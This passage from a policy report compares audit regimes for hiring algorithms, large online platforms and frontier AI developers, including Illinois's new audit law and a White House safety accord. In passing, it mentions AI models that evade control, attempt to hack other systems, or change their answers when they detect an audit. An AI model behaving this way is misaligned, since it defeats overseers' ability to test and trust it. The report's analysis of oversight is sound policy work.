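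Some of the 95% of employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight does not need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and does not have to disclose the decision.

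The 373 employers without a posted report could therefore all have been breaking the law, or none of them. Some may have used no tool, while others may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and then decided that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is lawful. The published reports are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general, since employers with good results have more reason to publish.

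In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Candidates are also unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them the employer uses one.

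The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They could not confirm these cases because a website does not show how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

The city could require every large employer to file a statement each year, either attaching its audit or explaining why it did not need one. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors could check a random sample of the explanations.

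### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission publishes a list of them, so it is clear which ones must be audited. The auditor cannot have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result.

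These audits must provide reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels used in accounting. The auditor reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each of the platform's duties. A platform with a negative result has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not.

The first reports appeared in late 2024, many of them from large accounting and consulting firms. Auditors typically passed a platform on most of its duties and failed it on some. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative than the overall opinion, because a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with one late report can therefore receive the same overall opinion as one with a dozen serious breaches.

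The method's main weakness is that the most important duties are vague. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections, and adopt measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a public archive of advertisements, but there is no accepted test of whether its measures to protect teenagers are effective. The auditor may instead check that the platform followed its own procedure. Meßmer and Degeling proposed in 2023 that auditors turn such duties into specific risk scenarios and test those. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers got no audit opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

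In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It objected to the design of X's blue checkmark, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data, three faults that were visible from outside the company. The Commission had opened the case in 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out, so the audits did not start the case.

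The audits may have led platforms to fix problems before the Commission acted, and the platforms' replies list changes they promised to make. But the duty took effect for every large platform within a short period, so there is no comparison group like the one in Gujarat to show how many of these changes the platforms would have made anyway.

### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

Illinois passed the first US state law to require audits of frontier developers. The state Senate approved SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

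The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits, from 1 January 2028, of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that qualifies later gets 90 days to prepare. The law covers only catastrophic risk, not harms such as bias in a hiring model. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

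The Act requires an audit only of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. Section 10 requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish a report with each new model. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, and whistleblower protections are in Section 20. An auditor could look at how the developer responds to incidents, because the framework has to describe this, but need not check that the developer reported every incident on time.

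Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor may therefore have to compare a developer's public claims with its internal test results, which outsiders have rarely been able to do.

The developer writes the framework and sets most of its thresholds. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards if a model succeeds on more than 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and a new model succeeds on 48%. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test properly and followed its rule. The model may still be dangerous, because the 50% threshold may be too high or the tasks may be too hard. A favourable report would show that the developer kept its commitments and followed the other rules in Section 10, but it would not certify that the model was safe.

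**Who can be the auditor.** The Illinois law requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards, though none yet exist for this kind of audit. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence or accreditation. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the law does not limit how many years an auditor can stay with one client or explicitly ban it from selling that client consulting services.

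The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. The text does not mention model weights, interviews with staff or the right to run tests, so the auditor and developer could disagree about whether any of these are necessary. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict taking notes and copying or keeping documents.

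The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The report names everyone who worked on the audit, discloses conflicts of interest, and describes the methods and the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

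Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the developer can make the same redactions if they request access to the report. State officials may therefore have to decide whether to sue a developer without seeing the most sensitive evidence against it. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform that removes confidential information from its public report must send regulators the complete version.

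Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit is a violation, and so is failing to follow the framework. A bad report is not itself a violation, but it could provide grounds for a lawsuit if it shows that the developer didn't follow the framework. The maximum penalty for a first skipped audit is about the same as the lowest cost estimate for an audit at the second assurance level, so the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to comply, and the publicity would probably matter more.

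The law lets developers follow a federal rule instead if the state agency finds that the rule's requirements for incident reporting and outside audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. No federal rule currently requires such audits.

### Weaker duties in California, New York and the EU

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and all three apply to large developers with revenue above $500 million. Only the Illinois law also requires an audit. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

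California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The developer's reports on new models must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require an audit, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The public can still compare what developers disclose. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also lacks an audit requirement. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and California gives them 15 days.

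The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides for more outside testing than either of these laws. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable because so few evaluators exist, but it means the shortage can excuse a developer from outside testing.

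Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's mandatory duties. The evaluators mostly test models, while the Illinois auditor mostly checks whether the company followed its rules, so a developer subject to both would get two partial views. For example, the evaluators might establish that a model can help with a cyberattack, and the auditor might establish that the company followed its procedure when it found out.

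### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a two-page accord with four layers of oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any attempts to hack other systems
2. have an internal team check that these controls work
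3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them as well
4. have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

This structure resembles financial auditing, where internal auditors and an outside firm both report to a board committee. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Mascellino adds that the companies accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

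The accord had no deadlines until December. According to Stan, each company is now to form its internal team, announce a roadmap for technical controls and hire its auditor by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post reports that the companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027, when the minimum standards for those controls are due. Because this is only an aim, a company could miss the committee date without breaking its promise.

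Besides the gaps over auditors' qualifications and independence, the accord's four layers do not specify how much access the auditor gets, what standard the controls must meet, or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also broad enough that a company could hire an accounting firm to examine its records for a year, or pay a laboratory to test one model for two weeks, and claim in either case to have met the commitment. Desai warns that two developers could meet it with assessments of very different rigour.

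None of the dated commitments names an auditor. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins. An audit under the accord could still serve as that trial if the company gave the auditor similar access and the audit covered the same questions.

### Proposals in Congress

A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would go further than Illinois by requiring audits of frontier developers twice a year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, attributes this bipartisan draft to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A developer that releases a model every two months would release three models between audits, instead of six under yearly audits.

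The same draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release in June, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected. A freeze passed in 2027 could stop the Illinois audits before they began. Whether that would be a loss depends on how soon the federal audits replaced them and whether the federal results became public. In September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation.

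A federal system would also need rules on who may audit. Under one proposed model, the government would license private verification organisations, and developers would choose among them. The licensing agency would check each organisation's expertise and methods, and could revoke its licence for poor work. This would fill the gap in the Illinois law, which leaves developers to judge whether an auditor is competent. But developers would still have an incentive to choose the most lenient organisation, and in Gujarat the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest.

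The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would handle both accreditation and funding, so auditors would depend less on developers for income. Like the PCAOB, the body would need protection from political pressure.

### Should audits be mandatory?

The simplest argument for a legal duty is that voluntary audits reach only the companies that agree to them. A developer with something to hide can refuse, narrow the questions or end the arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists complains that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they chose. That overlooks testing by government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but those bodies usually depend on developers' cooperation too.

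Supporters often compare AI auditing to accounting. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like accounting firms, investigating safety protocols and legal compliance. The comparison is useful for records and procedures, which accountants know how to check. It is less convincing for a model's behaviour because a model, unlike a set of accounts, can change its answers when it detects an audit.

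A legal duty to be audited can also improve the evidence before an audit begins. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. A developer that expects an audit in 2028 has reason to record in 2027 who approved a release and what the tests had shown by then.

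Trump has made the opposite case, telling reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into models because they are so complex, and praising the companies' "self-policing". Complexity is a good reason to doubt a general verdict on a model's safety, but it does little to justify avoiding all outside scrutiny. An auditor can find out whether a company ran a promised test before releasing a model without understanding every weight. METR's short investigation at OpenAI also shows that outsiders can learn a lot.

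Companies worry more about cost and duplication. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, and a developer may soon have to undergo three different examinations, for Illinois, the EU and the White House. But the Illinois duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Desai's warning that expensive assurance could shut out smaller firms would matter more if lawmakers lowered that threshold.

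A harder objection to mandatory audits is that auditors still lack reliable methods for some of the most important questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes benefits of outside assessment, such as fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. It also warns that tests often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that experts disagree about the main risks. If the law requires auditors to reach conclusions anyway, those conclusions may be uninformative, as the vaguer parts of the Digital Services Act suggest. Lawmakers could start with duties that auditors can already check, such as a developer's duty to run the tests it promised, and add others as the methods improve.

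Some critics think audits do too little. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued after the accord that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Audits and liability can support each other, because a report on what a company knew is useful evidence in court. Injured people cannot sue under the Illinois law, but it preserves their rights under other laws. A published audit could therefore be used in a lawsuit, which gives developers a reason both to fix the problems it describes and to keep the auditor's questions narrow.
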